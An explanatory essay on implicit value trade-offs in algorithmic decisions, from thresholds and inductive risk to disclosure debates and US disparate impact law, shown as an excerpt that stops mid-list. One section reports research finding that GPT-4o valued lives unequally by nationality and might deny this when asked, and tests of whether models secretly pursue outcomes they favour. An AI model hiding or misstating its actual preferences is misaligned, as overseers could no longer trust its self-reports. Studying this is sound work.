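An agency that leaves its software's decision threshold at 0.5 is acting as if a missed case and a wrong flag were equally bad. That is a strong assumption in decisions about, say, cancer or imprisonment, and it affects those decisions even if nobody at the agency has thought about it.

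By the same formula, the diabetes thresholds that equalised miss rates imply that a missed case is as bad as 110 unnecessary tests for White patients (at a threshold of 0.9%) but only 39 for Asian patients (at 2.5%). Someone could easily ask for equal miss rates without realising that this requires treating a missed case as nearly three times as serious, relative to an unnecessary test, in a White patient as in an Asian one.

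However, the formula gives only the weights that would make a threshold the best one, and is not evidence that anyone held them. The Kansas mental health programme had 500 places, so its cut-off depended on how many people it could help. A bigger budget would have lowered the cut-off without anyone changing their mind about how bad it is to miss someone. The calculation is also wrong if the scores are inaccurate. If a tool overstates every risk by ten percentage points, people at a threshold of 0.2 have an actual risk of 0.1, so the threshold implies that a missed case is as bad as nine wrong flags instead of four.

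### Inductive risk

The philosopher of science Richard Rudner made a similar argument in 1953, when he claimed that scientists must make ethical judgements as part of their work. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on "how serious a mistake would be". This is the argument from inductive risk, the risk of being wrong when a conclusion goes beyond the evidence. In Johnson's version of Rudner's example, a manufacturer should be much more certain that a batch of buckles is sound if they are for seat belts than if they are for trouser belts.

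Johnson extends the argument to algorithms. For a program that recognises human shapes, 75% accuracy is merely annoying if it switches on the lights in an office, but it needs to be nearly perfect if it stops a self-driving car from hitting pedestrians. Engineers cannot work out which standard to use from data about shapes, however much they have. Biddle (2020), in *On Predicting Recidivism*, applies work on this kind of risk to tools like COMPAS and finds value judgements in the trade-offs their designers have to make.

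The best-known reply comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who argued in 1956 that scientists shouldn't accept or reject hypotheses, but should report probabilities and let other people decide what to do. Someone could defend COMPAS in this way. Its maker's guide for practitioners treats the score as an assessment, which staff then interpret and use to make a plan. As Johnson notes, a judge could use the same score to refuse bail or to offer a defendant help with staying out of trouble. The harm from a mistake differs greatly between those two uses, and the maker doesn't control which one the judge chooses.

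Rudner had anticipated this objection. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 70% has also accepted a hypothesis, that 70% is the right figure, and could be wrong about it. Jeffrey's defenders say that having a degree of confidence is not an act, so there are no consequences to weigh. Critics answer that this describes an ideal reasoner, not real scientists. Johnson allows that a computer might come closer to the ideal, but points out that most systems in use go beyond assigning probabilities and classify people, which triggers a decision.

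Jeffrey's advice still seems good, within limits. If a vendor supplies calibrated probabilities, a court can set a threshold that fits its own view of how much harm each kind of error does, which it can't do if the vendor supplies only "flag" or "no flag". But a COMPAS score of 7 out of 10 is not a probability, and research that Johnson cites finds that such scores sway judges. Supplying probabilities also doesn't change the earlier choices, since even a perfectly calibrated probability of arrest is not a probability of crime. And dividing the work this way can produce an unnoticed trade-off, if the vendor assumes that judges will weigh the harms and the judges assume that the vendor already has.

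In *Values in Machine Learning*, Sterkenburg argues that some of Johnson's other arguments for the role of values are too quick. He thinks engineers often have good reasons for choosing a method that concern only how well it learns from data, and that a blanket claim that everything is value-laden obscures these reasons. But he agrees that putting them into practice always involves ethical or social judgements too. He and Johnson therefore disagree mainly about how much of the design those judgements affect.

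### Weights that nobody set

A threshold is at least a number that someone could look up. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have no such setting, but researchers have tried to infer one from the models' choices. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave models pairs of outcomes, such as different numbers of people from two countries surviving an illness, and made them answer only "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders. Then they fitted a utility, or numerical value, to every outcome, so that the larger the difference in utility, the more often the model chose the higher-valued outcome.

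To compare countries, they fitted a utility curve for each one, U(N) = a × ln(N) + b, where N is the number of lives. Two sets of lives count as worth the same to the model when their utilities are equal. If a is 1 for two countries and their values of b differ by 2.3, then ten lives from the country with the lower b count as worth the same as one life from the other, because ln(10) is about 2.3.

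Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives. It also valued lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China above lives in the United States. The model may deny having any such preference if asked directly. They attribute these values to training and found no sign that anyone had intended them. If they are right, this is an extreme case of an unnoticed trade-off, because even the model's makers could not have found these relative values in a settings file.

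But the result depends heavily on how researchers ask. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) had GPT-4o compare the same 11 countries on two rating scales. It favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no middle option, but chose the neutral midpoint, "No preference", every time on a five-point scale. They conclude that the unequal values are largely a product of the forced choice. Their figures aren't directly comparable with the ten-to-one ratio because they averaged ratings and did not calculate exchange rates.

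A neutral answer isn't conclusive either. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026) defends forced choices by arguing that developers train models to hedge when asked about values, and that a model's leanings appear once it has to pick. The wording of the original question is also a problem. It asked "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" without saying that choosing one group meant letting the other die, so a model might answer as if comparing two pieces of news rather than deciding whom to save.

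Later studies disagree about whether there is a stable set of values to find:

- Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, used 100 statements in seven versions each (the original, three weaker and three stronger), and checked whether models chose the stronger versions at least as often against a fixed alternative. Three sizes of GPT-5.4 did so without any reversal in 25% to 54% of cases, and in 58% to 74% when they could reason first. One small dip counts as a failure, so the test is strict. It also left out statements that vary only in quantity, which probably excludes numbers of lives.
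- Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested models' estimates of what a person would pay for things, and found that no single utility function could faithfully summarise them.
- Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the forced-choice method on seven newer models, with outcomes that included lives saved by nationality. The fitted rankings correctly predicted 94% of choices that the researchers had held back.

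Zhou and Ackerman then tested whether the rankings affect anything else. They told each model that if its essay, translation or other piece of writing won a competition, a sponsor would fund a certain outcome. Judges who couldn't see the promised outcome preferred the work done for a high-ranked outcome 51% of the time, no better than chance. Urging the models to try hard raised the figure to 77%. So the models don't seem to work towards the outcomes they rank highly, which is reassuring to anyone who feared they did so secretly.

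This is less reassuring when someone uses a model to choose between people. If a charity asked a language model which of two patients to fund, making that forced choice would be the model's job, and a consistent leaning would matter whether or not it motivated anything. The ten-to-one figure is a poor guide to what the model would choose, because the answers change so much with the wording. The charity would have to test the model on the question it plans to ask, using cases that differ only in nationality.

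Mazeika and colleagues propose replacing such weights with chosen ones, and in an experiment they trained a model to match the preferences of a citizens' assembly. That would make the choice more deliberate, although they simulated the assembly from census profiles.

### What deliberateness changes

If a blameless member of group A loses her benefits for a month, her rent is just as late under all four descriptions of the agency, whether or not anyone meant it to happen. If the harm were all that mattered morally, distinguishing unnoticed from deliberate trade-offs would be useful only for predicting which ones people are likely to fix.

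Whether the managers knew does seem to matter for blame. Managers who knew they could halve the wrong flags with little downside, and didn't, have done something worse than managers who had no idea. But not knowing is only sometimes an excuse. Johnson quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas, who says scientists' authority brings a responsibility "to be neither reckless nor negligent". Reckless people know of a risk and ignore it, while negligent people fail to notice a risk that a careful person would have seen. The managers who foresaw the gap and never looked for an alternative may be reckless. The managers who never calculated the rates may be negligent, depending on how easy the check was, how much harm was at stake and whether they had any warning.

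The maker of the hospital tool had the data to repeat the researchers' analysis, so it could apparently have checked earlier, though it had less warning than a company would have today. Since that study appeared in 2019, anyone who uses spending as a stand-in for illness has had good reason to check how this affects Black patients, so ignorance that was once forgivable can now be negligent.

A duty to inquire can't require checking everything, because there are far too many groups to compare. It would be reasonable to start where mistakes do the most damage and where a group has a history of mistreatment. Individual engineers may also lack the training to see what needs checking, so Johnson suggests ethical review boards like the ones that approve research on human subjects. Those boards exist partly because scientists made bad decisions on their own.

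Many philosophers think that intending a harm is worse than foreseeing it. The doctrine of double effect holds that it can be permissible to cause a harm as a side effect even when it would be wrong to aim at it. One test of whether a harm is intended is whether the plan would still succeed without it. An agency trying to catch fraud would still succeed if its wrong flags in group A disappeared, but an employer who picked a target in order to keep Black applicants out would fail if they got in. Other philosophers, such as T. M. Scanlon, argue that intentions matter mainly for judging the person and seldom settle whether the act was permissible.

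For most algorithmic disparities, this disagreement matters less than it might appear. Double effect excuses a side effect only if the good achieved is important enough to justify it and, on many versions, only if the person has tried to reduce the harm. The agency that foresaw the gap and went ahead without looking for an alternative doesn't meet the second condition. It may not be guilty of malice, since it didn't intend the gap, but it still has to explain why it didn't try moving its staff.

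Blaming only people who knew would also reward organisations for not measuring disparities. A firm that suspects a disparity and avoids checking is morally much closer to one that conceals a disparity than to one that honestly missed it. A similar problem arises in discrimination law wherever a rule depends on intent.

Unnoticed and deliberate choices also differ in the reasons available to the people affected. Sterkenburg borrows a distinction between motivating reasons, which someone actually acted on, and justifying reasons, which count in favour of an act regardless of who did it or why. In an example he takes from the philosopher Zina Ward, a politician votes to expand health benefits for the elderly because he owns a nursing home company, but defends the vote as a remedy for inequality. CarCorp could likewise have defended its cut-off on the grounds that it might introduce dealers to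 borrowers they would otherwise ignore. That might have been a good argument for keeping the cut-off, but the company's staff chose 500 because the data were messy. Since concern for fairness had not guided this choice, a borrower would have had no assurance that it would guide the next change to the system.

Being deliberate doesn't make a choice right. Someone who carefully weighs the options and decides that members of A hardly matter has done worse than someone who arrived at a fair threshold by luck. But someone who chooses deliberately can at least give their reasons, and change the choice if those reasons turn out to be bad.

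Once someone, such as a journalist, shows the agency its own error rates, the trade-off is no longer unnoticed, and keeping the tool unchanged is a decision to leave a known gap in place. Whoever has the power to change or withdraw the tool is responsible for that decision, even if they had no part in building it.

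## Whether trade-offs should be stated openly

An agency can choose a trade-off deliberately without disclosing it. It may fear a lawsuit, but it may also have more respectable motives, and some serious writers think that certain trade-offs are better left unstated. The case for stating them starts from a comparison between software and the people it replaces.

### What people can inspect

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) argue in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* that discrimination should be easier to prove when an algorithm is involved. A manager who rejects a woman may lie about the reason or may not know it. The paper cites experiments by Latané and Darley in which people were less likely to help a stranger when more bystanders were around, but persistently denied that the others had influenced them. A manager could be just as sincere and mistaken in denying that an applicant's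 sex made any difference.

An investigator can examine a software tool's target, its inputs and the past cases it was trained on. She can run the tool on an applicant's file, change one detail and run it again, which she can't do with a manager's decision. She can also train another model with a different target and compare the disparities.

The same method can quantify a trade-off. Kleinberg and colleagues used the records of 4,274 white and 469 Black students at American colleges to simulate admitting the half with the best predicted grades. They then varied how many Black students each model admitted. When 14% of the admitted class under each model went on to earn a grade average below 2.75, Black students made up 7% of the class under the model that ignored race and 19% under the one that used it. School records predicted college grades differently for the two groups, so the model that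 ignored race misranked many Black applicants. The law might not allow the better model, but an admissions committee could use such a simulation to see how much each further increase in diversity would lower grades.

The committee would still have to decide whether to accept the trade-off. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a hiring model that selects workers who are 1% more productive than those a rival model selects, but hires 10% fewer minority workers. Many people would judge the model differently if the two percentages were swapped. When a human manager does the hiring, neither figure normally exists, so nobody has to say which trade-off is acceptable.

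They also show how to divide a gap in scores into parts. Let D(f) be the gap between two groups in average true productivity, D(g) the gap in the outcome the designer chose to predict, D(h) the gap in the predictions that the available inputs would ideally support, and D(t) the gap in the scores that the tool gives. Then

D(t) = D(f) + [D(g) − D(f)] + [D(h) − D(g)] + [D(t) − D(h)]

The terms cancel, so the equation is always true. It is useful because each part has a different source. If the four gaps are 4, 7, 9 and 10 points, then 4 of the 10 points come from a real difference in productivity, while the target added 3, the inputs 2 and the training 1. An investigator with full access can estimate the last three gaps, but not the first, because firms record things like sales and attendance, not true productivity. The investigator therefore can't separate a real difference from the effect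 of a badly chosen target without an independent measure, such as the diagnoses in the hospital study.

Making an algorithm's trade-offs visible depends on records and access that are often missing. Kleinberg and colleagues want the law to make firms store every component of an algorithm, including its training data, and open them to examination and experiment. Some online systems, such as web search, retrain so often that their owners may keep no snapshot to examine. Public agencies often buy tools from vendors who want to keep the workings secret. Storage could be expensive, though Kleinberg and colleagues point out that after the 2008 financial crisis American law made firms record every transaction in the swaps market. They warn that without such safeguards, discrimination could become harder to detect than it is now.

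Even good records show what someone chose more clearly than why. CarCorp's files would have contained the cut-off of 500, but perhaps not the reason for it. Other records can help test a stated reason. For example, a firm that claims it predicted attendance because it values attendance will look dishonest if it has never mentioned attendance in a performance review.

### Learning one's values by choosing

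The political scientist Charles Lindblom doubted that officials could state their values in advance, even if they wanted to. In *The Science of "Muddling" Through*, Lindblom (1959) imagines an administrator making inflation policy who might rank everything that matters, such as full employment, reasonable profits and the protection of small savings, and then look for the policy that achieves the most. Lindblom thought this was impossible in practice, because how much a person values one thing against another depends on how much of each is at stake. In a passage that Narayanan quotes, he says he can describe how he weighs freedom against security only by saying which specific policies he would prefer. In his view, officials discover their values by comparing a few policies and choosing one, and they can agree that a policy is good without agreeing on what it is for.

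If Lindblom is right, an agency that has to publish its values before building anything will have to invent them. A manager asked how many extra wrong flags in group B she would accept to prevent one in group A might say "one", because people count equally. Then she sees the options from the earlier example and prefers to move staff from checking B's flags to checking A's, which prevents 50 wrong flags in A and adds 80 in B, or 1.6 for each one prevented. Both answers are honest, but she hadn't thought about what a 40% false positive rate in A would be like until she saw it in the table.

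Software makes this harder, because someone has to give it an objective before training starts. Narayanan fears the objective will come from the most persistent party, or from engineers with no authority to set it. He suggests that agencies settle their goals while they build and test models, so analysts can see the trade-offs in concrete policies.

The builders might train half a dozen candidate models and report the wrong flags and missed cases in each group. The managers would pick one, and the builders would work out what weights the choice implies. A manager who does not want to count a wrong flag in group A as 1.6 wrong flags in group B can then change her choice or revise her view of what she values. She can repeat this process several times before anyone loses a benefit, which an administrator in 1959 could rarely do.

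How options are presented can affect the choice. Bartels (2008) found that when people judged a harmful decision alone, their moral rules influenced whether they approved of it. When they judged both choices together, the total harm influenced their approval, but the distinction between doing harm and allowing it did not. A table of candidates may therefore help managers notice how much harm each one does, but also make them overlook the difference between wrongly stopping someone's benefits and failing to catch a fraud. Whoever draws up the shortlist also has considerable power, so the record should include the rejected candidates.

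Lindblom's argument is a reason not to announce weights before anyone has seen the options. It doesn't justify hiding the policy once it is chosen, since he thought the chosen policy was the best available description of a person's values.

### Putting a price on suffering

The legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Philip Bobbitt gave a reason for silence that also applies after the choice. Their book *Tragic Choices* (1978) is about how societies allocate things that people suffer or die without. Technological progress doesn't end this problem, because a new machine may have to be rationed once it exists. Kirkus Reviews' notice of the book explains that new technology tends to create more scarcity, and that most of the book's examples come from medicine.

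The argument is roughly that stating trade-offs openly may weaken two beliefs that protect people: that life has no price and that everyone's life matters equally. Many societies hold these beliefs, but no society can afford to save everyone. A government that announces what it will pay to save a life, or whose life comes last, contradicts these beliefs in public. So societies often obscure the choice. They might leave it to a body that, like a jury, gives no reasons, or set a budget without mentioning the patients who will die because it is too small.

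Futility Closet's *The Evil Deity* (2010) quotes a thought experiment that Calabresi gave his students. A deity offers society any gift it likes, as long as the gift doesn't save lives. In exchange, the deity will choose a thousand young people at random each year to die horribly. Almost all the students refuse. Calabresi then asks how the gift differs from the car, which at the time killed about 55,000 people a year.

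Cars differ in some ways, since drivers accept part of the risk and nobody picks the victims. But the students also seem to be reacting to being told about the deaths before they decide. This can support either stating trade-offs openly or leaving them unstated. If cars are worth the deaths, stating the number in advance might have led people to refuse something good. If they aren't, leaving it unstated has helped a terrible trade-off to last.

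Governments sometimes state these trade-offs openly. *Efficient Ethical Principles for Making Fatal Choices* (2021), an article in the Notre Dame Law Review, describes how American agencies put a money value on reducing the risk of death when they assess safety regulations. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Agencies use such figures both to justify and to reject safety rules, and it would be hard to show that the practice has made Americans care less about one another. But the figures cover small risks to unnamed people and appear in documents that few of them read, so the practice is only a weak test of what Calabresi and Bobbitt feared.

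A better reply is that concealing a trade-off harms the people who lose out. Concealment lets everyone go on believing that life has no price, but that belief is most comfortable for people who are in no danger. A blameless woman in group A whose benefits stop may think she has had bad luck or filled in a form wrongly. If she doesn't know that the tool has wrongly flagged 200 people in her group, she has little reason to look for the others or to ask for a different policy.

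Kidney dialysis shows what can happen when the choice is visible. In Seattle, a committee decided which patients would get treatment and live. According to an article in The New York Review of Books, Senator Henry Jackson called it a great tragedy that such an affluent country had to choose who would die, and said "I believe we can do better than that." Since 1973 a federal programme has covered everyone with life-threatening kidney disease. When the article appeared, the programme cost $3 billion a year, or $20,000 for each of its 150,000 patients.

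A hidden allocation would probably not have produced that result so quickly. But the case also fits Calabresi and Bobbitt's account, because Congress found the open choice unbearable and paid to eliminate it. Congress did not address rationing in general, and patients with other fatal diseases had no committee to draw attention to them.

### Outrage at the comparison

In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) tested how people react to those who make such comparisons. They gave 228 people a story about Robert, a hospital administrator. In one version, Robert could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for five-year-old Johnny or on things like equipment and doctors' salaries. The researchers call this a taboo trade-off because it weighs a sacred value against money. In the other version, Robert had to choose which of two dying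 boys would get the only liver. They call this a tragic trade-off because it weighs one sacred value against another.

The story also varied in what Robert chose and in whether he made the choice quickly and easily or agonised over it. Each participant read one of the eight versions. The table gives the average outrage at Robert's decision, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Robert's decision | After long thought | Quickly |
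|---|---|---|
| Money or Johnny: keeps the money for the hospital | 5.71 | 5.14 |
| Money or Johnny: saves Johnny | 3.43 | 1.51 |
| Two boys: saves the other boy | 3.33 | 4.31 |
| Two boys: saves Johnny | 3.05 | 4.43 |

People thought better of Robert for deliberating when he had to choose between two children, but worse of him when the choice was between a child and money. In the second case, even when he saved Johnny, outrage was more than twice as high if he had taken his time. An agency that carefully compared the harm of wrongly stopped benefits with staffing costs, and published the comparison, might therefore attract more anger than one that never considered the trade-off.

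Outrage can be evidence that something is wrong. Tetlock and colleagues draw on the philosophical idea that part of having some commitments is refusing to weigh them against other things. A parent who works out a fair price for their child, for example, has failed as a parent. But Johnny gets his liver whether Robert decides quickly or slowly, so the difference in outrage between those two versions can't reflect anything wrong with the result. It reflects a judgement of Robert's character, and perhaps a hasty one. The hospital's better equipment would presumably help other sick people, whom the story leaves out. If the story had included one of them, the taboo trade-off would have looked much more like a tragic one.

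Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that people often accept a taboo trade-off once someone redescribes it as routine or tragic. One way to tell whether the redescription is honest or salesmanship is to check where the money goes. If a welfare agency says that checking more of A's flags would mean cutting home care for the elderly, it should be able to point to the line in the budget.

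Outrage also varies with politics. In another of the 2000 experiments, the idea of a market in organs, votes or adoption rights outraged liberal, conservative and socialist student activists but hardly bothered the libertarians. There were only 12 libertarians, but groups that disagreed can't all have been right. It seems best to treat outrage as a reason to look for something the decider has missed, and then judge the decision by what turns up.

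Another experiment is closer to the problem of algorithmic disparities. The researchers asked 330 people to set the price of fire insurance for a house in a high-risk area. An accurate price was $1,000 there and $100 in the safest area, while a flat rate for everyone would have been $430. Some participants then learned that 70% of the people in the high-risk area were Black, compared with 10% in the safest one. Of these participants, 27 of the 52 with liberal views on race lowered their price, as did 9 of the 40 moderates and 2 of the 48 conservatives. Another 11 people, nine of them conservatives, raised it.

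The risk of fire had not changed. Some of those who cut the price may have seen that the higher price would add to an existing injustice, while others may have wanted to feel better about themselves. In either case, telling people about a disparity changed what they did, and not always in the way advocates of openness would hope.

### Agreeing on a rule but not on the reasons

Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who co-wrote *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, has also defended leaving some things unsaid. In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, Sunstein (1994) argues that law depends on "incompletely theorized agreements". People may all want to protect endangered species, though one cares about nature for its own sake, another about stable ecosystems and a third about new medicines. Judges can likewise agree on who wins a case, and on a narrow reason for it, without agreeing on a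 theory of justice. Sunstein thinks this helps people with deep disagreements live together, partly because they needn't attack one another's most basic commitments. Requiring every official to publish a complete justification could undermine agreements that work well.

What people have agreed on determines how much of this still applies when someone has to write the rule in code. Sometimes they agree on a principle but not on what it requires. Sunstein's examples include laws that require an agency to make regulation "feasible" or to provide "a margin of safety", and leave the details to people who took no part in the agreement. Software can't carry out an instruction to be fair to both groups, so an engineer has to turn it into thresholds and thereby settles the question that the legislators avoided.

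Agreement on a concrete rule survives much better. A speed limit of 60 miles an hour is already a number, and drivers can accept it without sharing a theory of punishment. Suppose three managers agree to move staff from checking B's flags to checking A's, which brings the false positive rates to 30% and 20%. One thinks a wrong flag in A counts twice as much as one in B, another thinks three times as much, and the third wants no group above 30%. They can put the new checking rule into the software without stating their reasons.

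The disagreement returns when circumstances change. If the agency could move a few more staff next year and bring the rates to 28% and 23%, it would prevent 10 wrong flags in A and add 24 in B. The change would be worth making only if a wrong flag in A counts at least 2.4 times as much as one in B. The second manager would favour it, the first would oppose it, and the third would see no need for it. If they had asked the software to find the best staffing plan, they would have had to agree on a weight at the start, and might never have agreed on anything. They can still put their agreement into code if they write down a rule and meet again when it needs changing.

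Courts can also adjust as they go, because they see one case at a time. Software applies the same rule to thousands of people, some of whom will be in situations no manager imagined. Sunstein defends some lawmaking "at the point of application", and a coded rule allows this only if staff can depart from it.

People who disagree about theory can still agree on a number by copying past decisions. Sunstein quotes Justice Stephen Breyer's explanation that the US Sentencing Commission relied on history, instead of working out a rational ranking of crimes, because there were good arguments on opposing sides. Training a model on past decisions avoids the argument in much the same way, and the model inherits whatever prejudice went into those decisions.

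### Outcomes, weights and reasons

People who call for openness may want an agency to state any of three things. In the staffing example, they would be:

- **The outcome:** the tool wrongly flags 30% of blameless people in A and 20% in B, or 310 people in all.
- **The weights:** the agency counts a wrong flag in A as at least 1.6 wrong flags in B.
- **The reasons:** for instance, blameless people in A faced by far the higher risk, and many of them can't manage a month without benefits.

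The objections to openness do not apply equally to disclosing the weights, the reasons and the outcome. Lindblom objects only to stating weights too early. Tetlock's experiments suggest that weights will cause most anger when one side of the comparison is money. Sunstein gives officials a good excuse for not publishing a whole moral theory, but he expects them to offer some reason, even a narrow one. Only Calabresi and Bobbitt's argument gives much support to hiding the outcome, which would harm the people whom the tool wrongly flags.

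An outcome can mislead if the agency publishes it alone. An agency that wrongly flags 30% of A and 20% of B looks indifferent to A until the reader learns that it rejected an option with rates of 40% and 10%. Anyone who has both pairs of rates and the size of each group can calculate the implied weight of 1.6, even if the managers never agreed on a weight. But a member of B can't learn from these figures why more people in her group should be wrongly flagged for the sake of people in A. She needs a reason that she could be expected to take seriously, and someone at the agency who has to answer if she doesn't accept it.

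## How discrimination law treats a known disparity

When an agency publishes its tool's error rates, the people affected can cite them in arguing against the tool, and a court can consider them as evidence. What the court can do with that evidence depends on two legal ideas, neither of which requires disparities to be zero. Disparate treatment is treating someone worse because of a protected trait such as race or sex. Disparate impact is using a neutral rule that disadvantages one group more than others and that its user can't justify. European lawyers call the corresponding ideas direct and indirect discrimination.

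### Neutral rules with unequal effects

Disparate impact entered American law with *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). A North Carolina power company reserved its better jobs for people with a high-school diploma or a passing score on standardised tests. In the 1960 census, 34% of the state's white men and 12% of its Black men had finished high school. The lower courts found no intent to discriminate. The Supreme Court ruled against the company anyway, because neither requirement was significantly related to doing the job well. It held that Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against discrimination at work, covers the consequences of employment practices as well as the motives behind them. Congress wrote disparate impact into the statute in 1991.

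The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), argues for narrowing this doctrine sharply, but it describes the three steps of a claim in the usual way:

1. The worker shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
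3. The worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

Suppose an employer uses the invented tool from earlier sections to reject applicants it flags as likely to quit within a year. It accepts 50% of group A and 80% of group B, so A's acceptance rate is 62.5% of B's. Under a federal rule of thumb, a rate below four fifths of the highest group's is usually evidence of a disparate impact. The rule compares acceptance rates, so the employer can't rebut that evidence by pointing out that 40% of the flags are wrong in both groups. That fact might help at the second step, where the employer has to show that a flag is a useful sign of how long someone will stay.

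If the employer succeeds there and nobody can show a better alternative, the gap is lawful, however large it is. Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, stresses that the law forbids only unjustified impact. She chaired the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces Title VII, from 2021 to 2025. Her example of unjustified impact is a trucking company that rejected women because of a test, with no evidence that the test was related to the job. Many of the women had already done such work successfully.

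An employer has to justify a disparate impact whether or not it had noticed one, so ignorance is no defence.

### Acting because of an effect or in spite of it

The Constitution sets a less strict standard. Its guarantee of equal protection binds governments, and courts find a violation only if officials had a discriminatory purpose. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court upheld a law that ranked every qualified veteran above every other candidate for many state jobs. More than 98% of the state's veterans were men, so the effect on women was plainly foreseeable. Helen Feeney got the second-highest score on one exam, but the state placed her sixth, behind five male veterans. The Court held that a discriminatory purpose means choosing a course at least partly "because of" the harm to a group, not merely "in spite of" it.

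Under this test, a welfare agency that knew about its tool's unequal error rates, regretted them and kept using the tool would be in the same legal position as one that had never calculated them. An agency would lose if someone proved that it wanted the disparity. So the constitutional rule gives managers no reason to check for a disparity, or to look for an alternative once they know about one.

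*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) involved a city that had checked its exam results for racial disparities. New Haven, Connecticut, held exams in 2003 to decide which firefighters to promote. Among the candidates for lieutenant, 25 of 43 white firefighters passed, as did 6 of 19 Black and 3 of 15 Hispanic firefighters. All ten people eligible for the eight vacancies were white. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate impact suit. Seventeen white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter who had passed then sued for disparate treatment, and the Supreme Court ruled for them 5–4.

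The Black pass rate was only 54% of the white rate, so the city had some reason to worry about disparate impact liability. But the Court held that an employer may take a race-based step to avoid that liability only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable. The gap in pass rates was not enough without strong evidence that the exams were not job-related, or that New Haven had refused an equally good alternative with less impact.

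### The record that measuring leaves

These rules create a dilemma for an employer. If it compares its results by race and then changes its tool, it has records showing that race played some part in the decision, and a rejected applicant could use them to allege disparate treatment. It would have no such records if it never made the comparison.

The Office of Legal Counsel regards this as a reason to narrow disparate impact. It points out that an employer often can't know whether a practice has an adverse impact without studying it, and argues that the rules therefore bring race into nearly all employment decisions. It also argues that even a race-neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. For this second claim, it relies partly on Justice Samuel Alito's dissent when the Supreme Court declined to review a ruling in favour of a Virginia school's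 race-neutral admissions policy.

*Ricci* itself permits more than this. The Court said that before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. The legal scholar Pauline Kim argues that New Haven went wrong by taking a result away from particular people who had studied for the exam and passed it. Nobody has a similar claim to a model still in development. In her view, a builder who tests a model for disparities and removes their causes is aware of race but has not treated any applicant differently because of it.

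Another legal scholar, Jason Bent, argues that the law also leaves room for some race-aware design as a form of affirmative action, which the Supreme Court allowed employers to adopt voluntarily in 1979 and 1987 decisions. Doing so has become riskier because the EEOC has withdrawn its 1979 guidelines on when employers could respond to a measured adverse impact with measures that considered race or sex. Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026) explains that employers can no longer defend themselves by saying they relied on those guidelines in good faith.

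The main corrections therefore carry very different risks for an American employer.

| Correction | Effect on applicants | Likely position under Title VII |
|---|---|---|
| Replace a badly chosen target or collect better data | One rule for everyone | Safest, because the employer has reasons unrelated to race |
| Choose the less unequal of two equally accurate models before using either | One rule for everyone, chosen partly for its effects by group | Lawful on Kim's view, but doubtful on the Office of Legal Counsel's |
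| Set a different threshold for each race or sex | The same score leads to different results | Congress banned this for employment tests in 1991 |
| Discard results after seeing them | People lose a result they had earned | Unlawful without a strong basis in evidence |

In the study of four public programmes described earlier, separate thresholds for different groups reduced disparities with little loss of accuracy. An American employer could not safely use them in hiring. An employer is safest if it notices a disparity before it uses a tool, because nobody yet has a result that a correction could take away.

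### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

The third step of a disparate impact claim resembles the distinction between avoidable disparities and forced trade-offs. An earlier section described a second model that makes as many errors as the invented tool but divides its wrong flags more evenly between A and B. As a hiring screen, it would accept 55% of A and 75% of B, raising the ratio of the two rates from 62.5% to 73%. An employer that knew about this model and refused to use it would struggle to defend the original tool, even though switching would be worse for some applicants from B.

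But an employer that never looked for another model can say that it never refused one. Emily Black, Pauline Kim, Solon Barocas and two co-authors argued in 2024 that the law should close this gap by requiring a firm to show, as part of its justification at the second step, that it searched reasonably for alternatives before using the model. They reasoned that many models usually predict a target about equally well, so the first accurate one a firm finds is seldom necessary to its business. The firm also has the data and can easily compare models during development, while a rejected applicant has neither the data nor the model.

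Their argument that the firm should search for a less unequal model is persuasive, because hardly anyone else can. It is less persuasive as a reading of the current statute, which makes the worker prove that there is an alternative. A "reasonable" search would also need a limit, because a firm can always train one more model. A model that looks less unequal on past cases may not remain so on later ones, so the firm would have to test it on those too.

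Legal Theory Blog's *Eboigbe on Code, Data, and Design in Algorithmic Discrimination* (2026) presents a paper that sorts biased systems by cause. A discriminatory rule deliberately written into the code falls under disparate treatment, and a pattern learned from skewed data falls under disparate impact. An untested design choice, such as which outcome to predict, falls under a duty to investigate, which Eboigbe considers underdeveloped.

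The Office of Legal Counsel would instead make the worker's task harder. On its reading, a practice passes the second step if it is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose. At the third step, the worker must prove that the alternative is equally effective, taking cost into account, and loses if its effectiveness is reasonably debatable. The opinion accepts that refusing an alternative with no downside suggests discrimination. Employers would therefore be liable mainly for disparities that they could have avoided without any downside, and only when an outsider could prove it. A cautious firm might not search for alternatives at all, since its own search could produce the proof.

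### The American position in December 2026

That opinion is part of a wider campaign. On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, directed the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact to enforce civil rights laws. Crowell's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) quotes its aim of eliminating such liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". Agencies have since acted in several fields:

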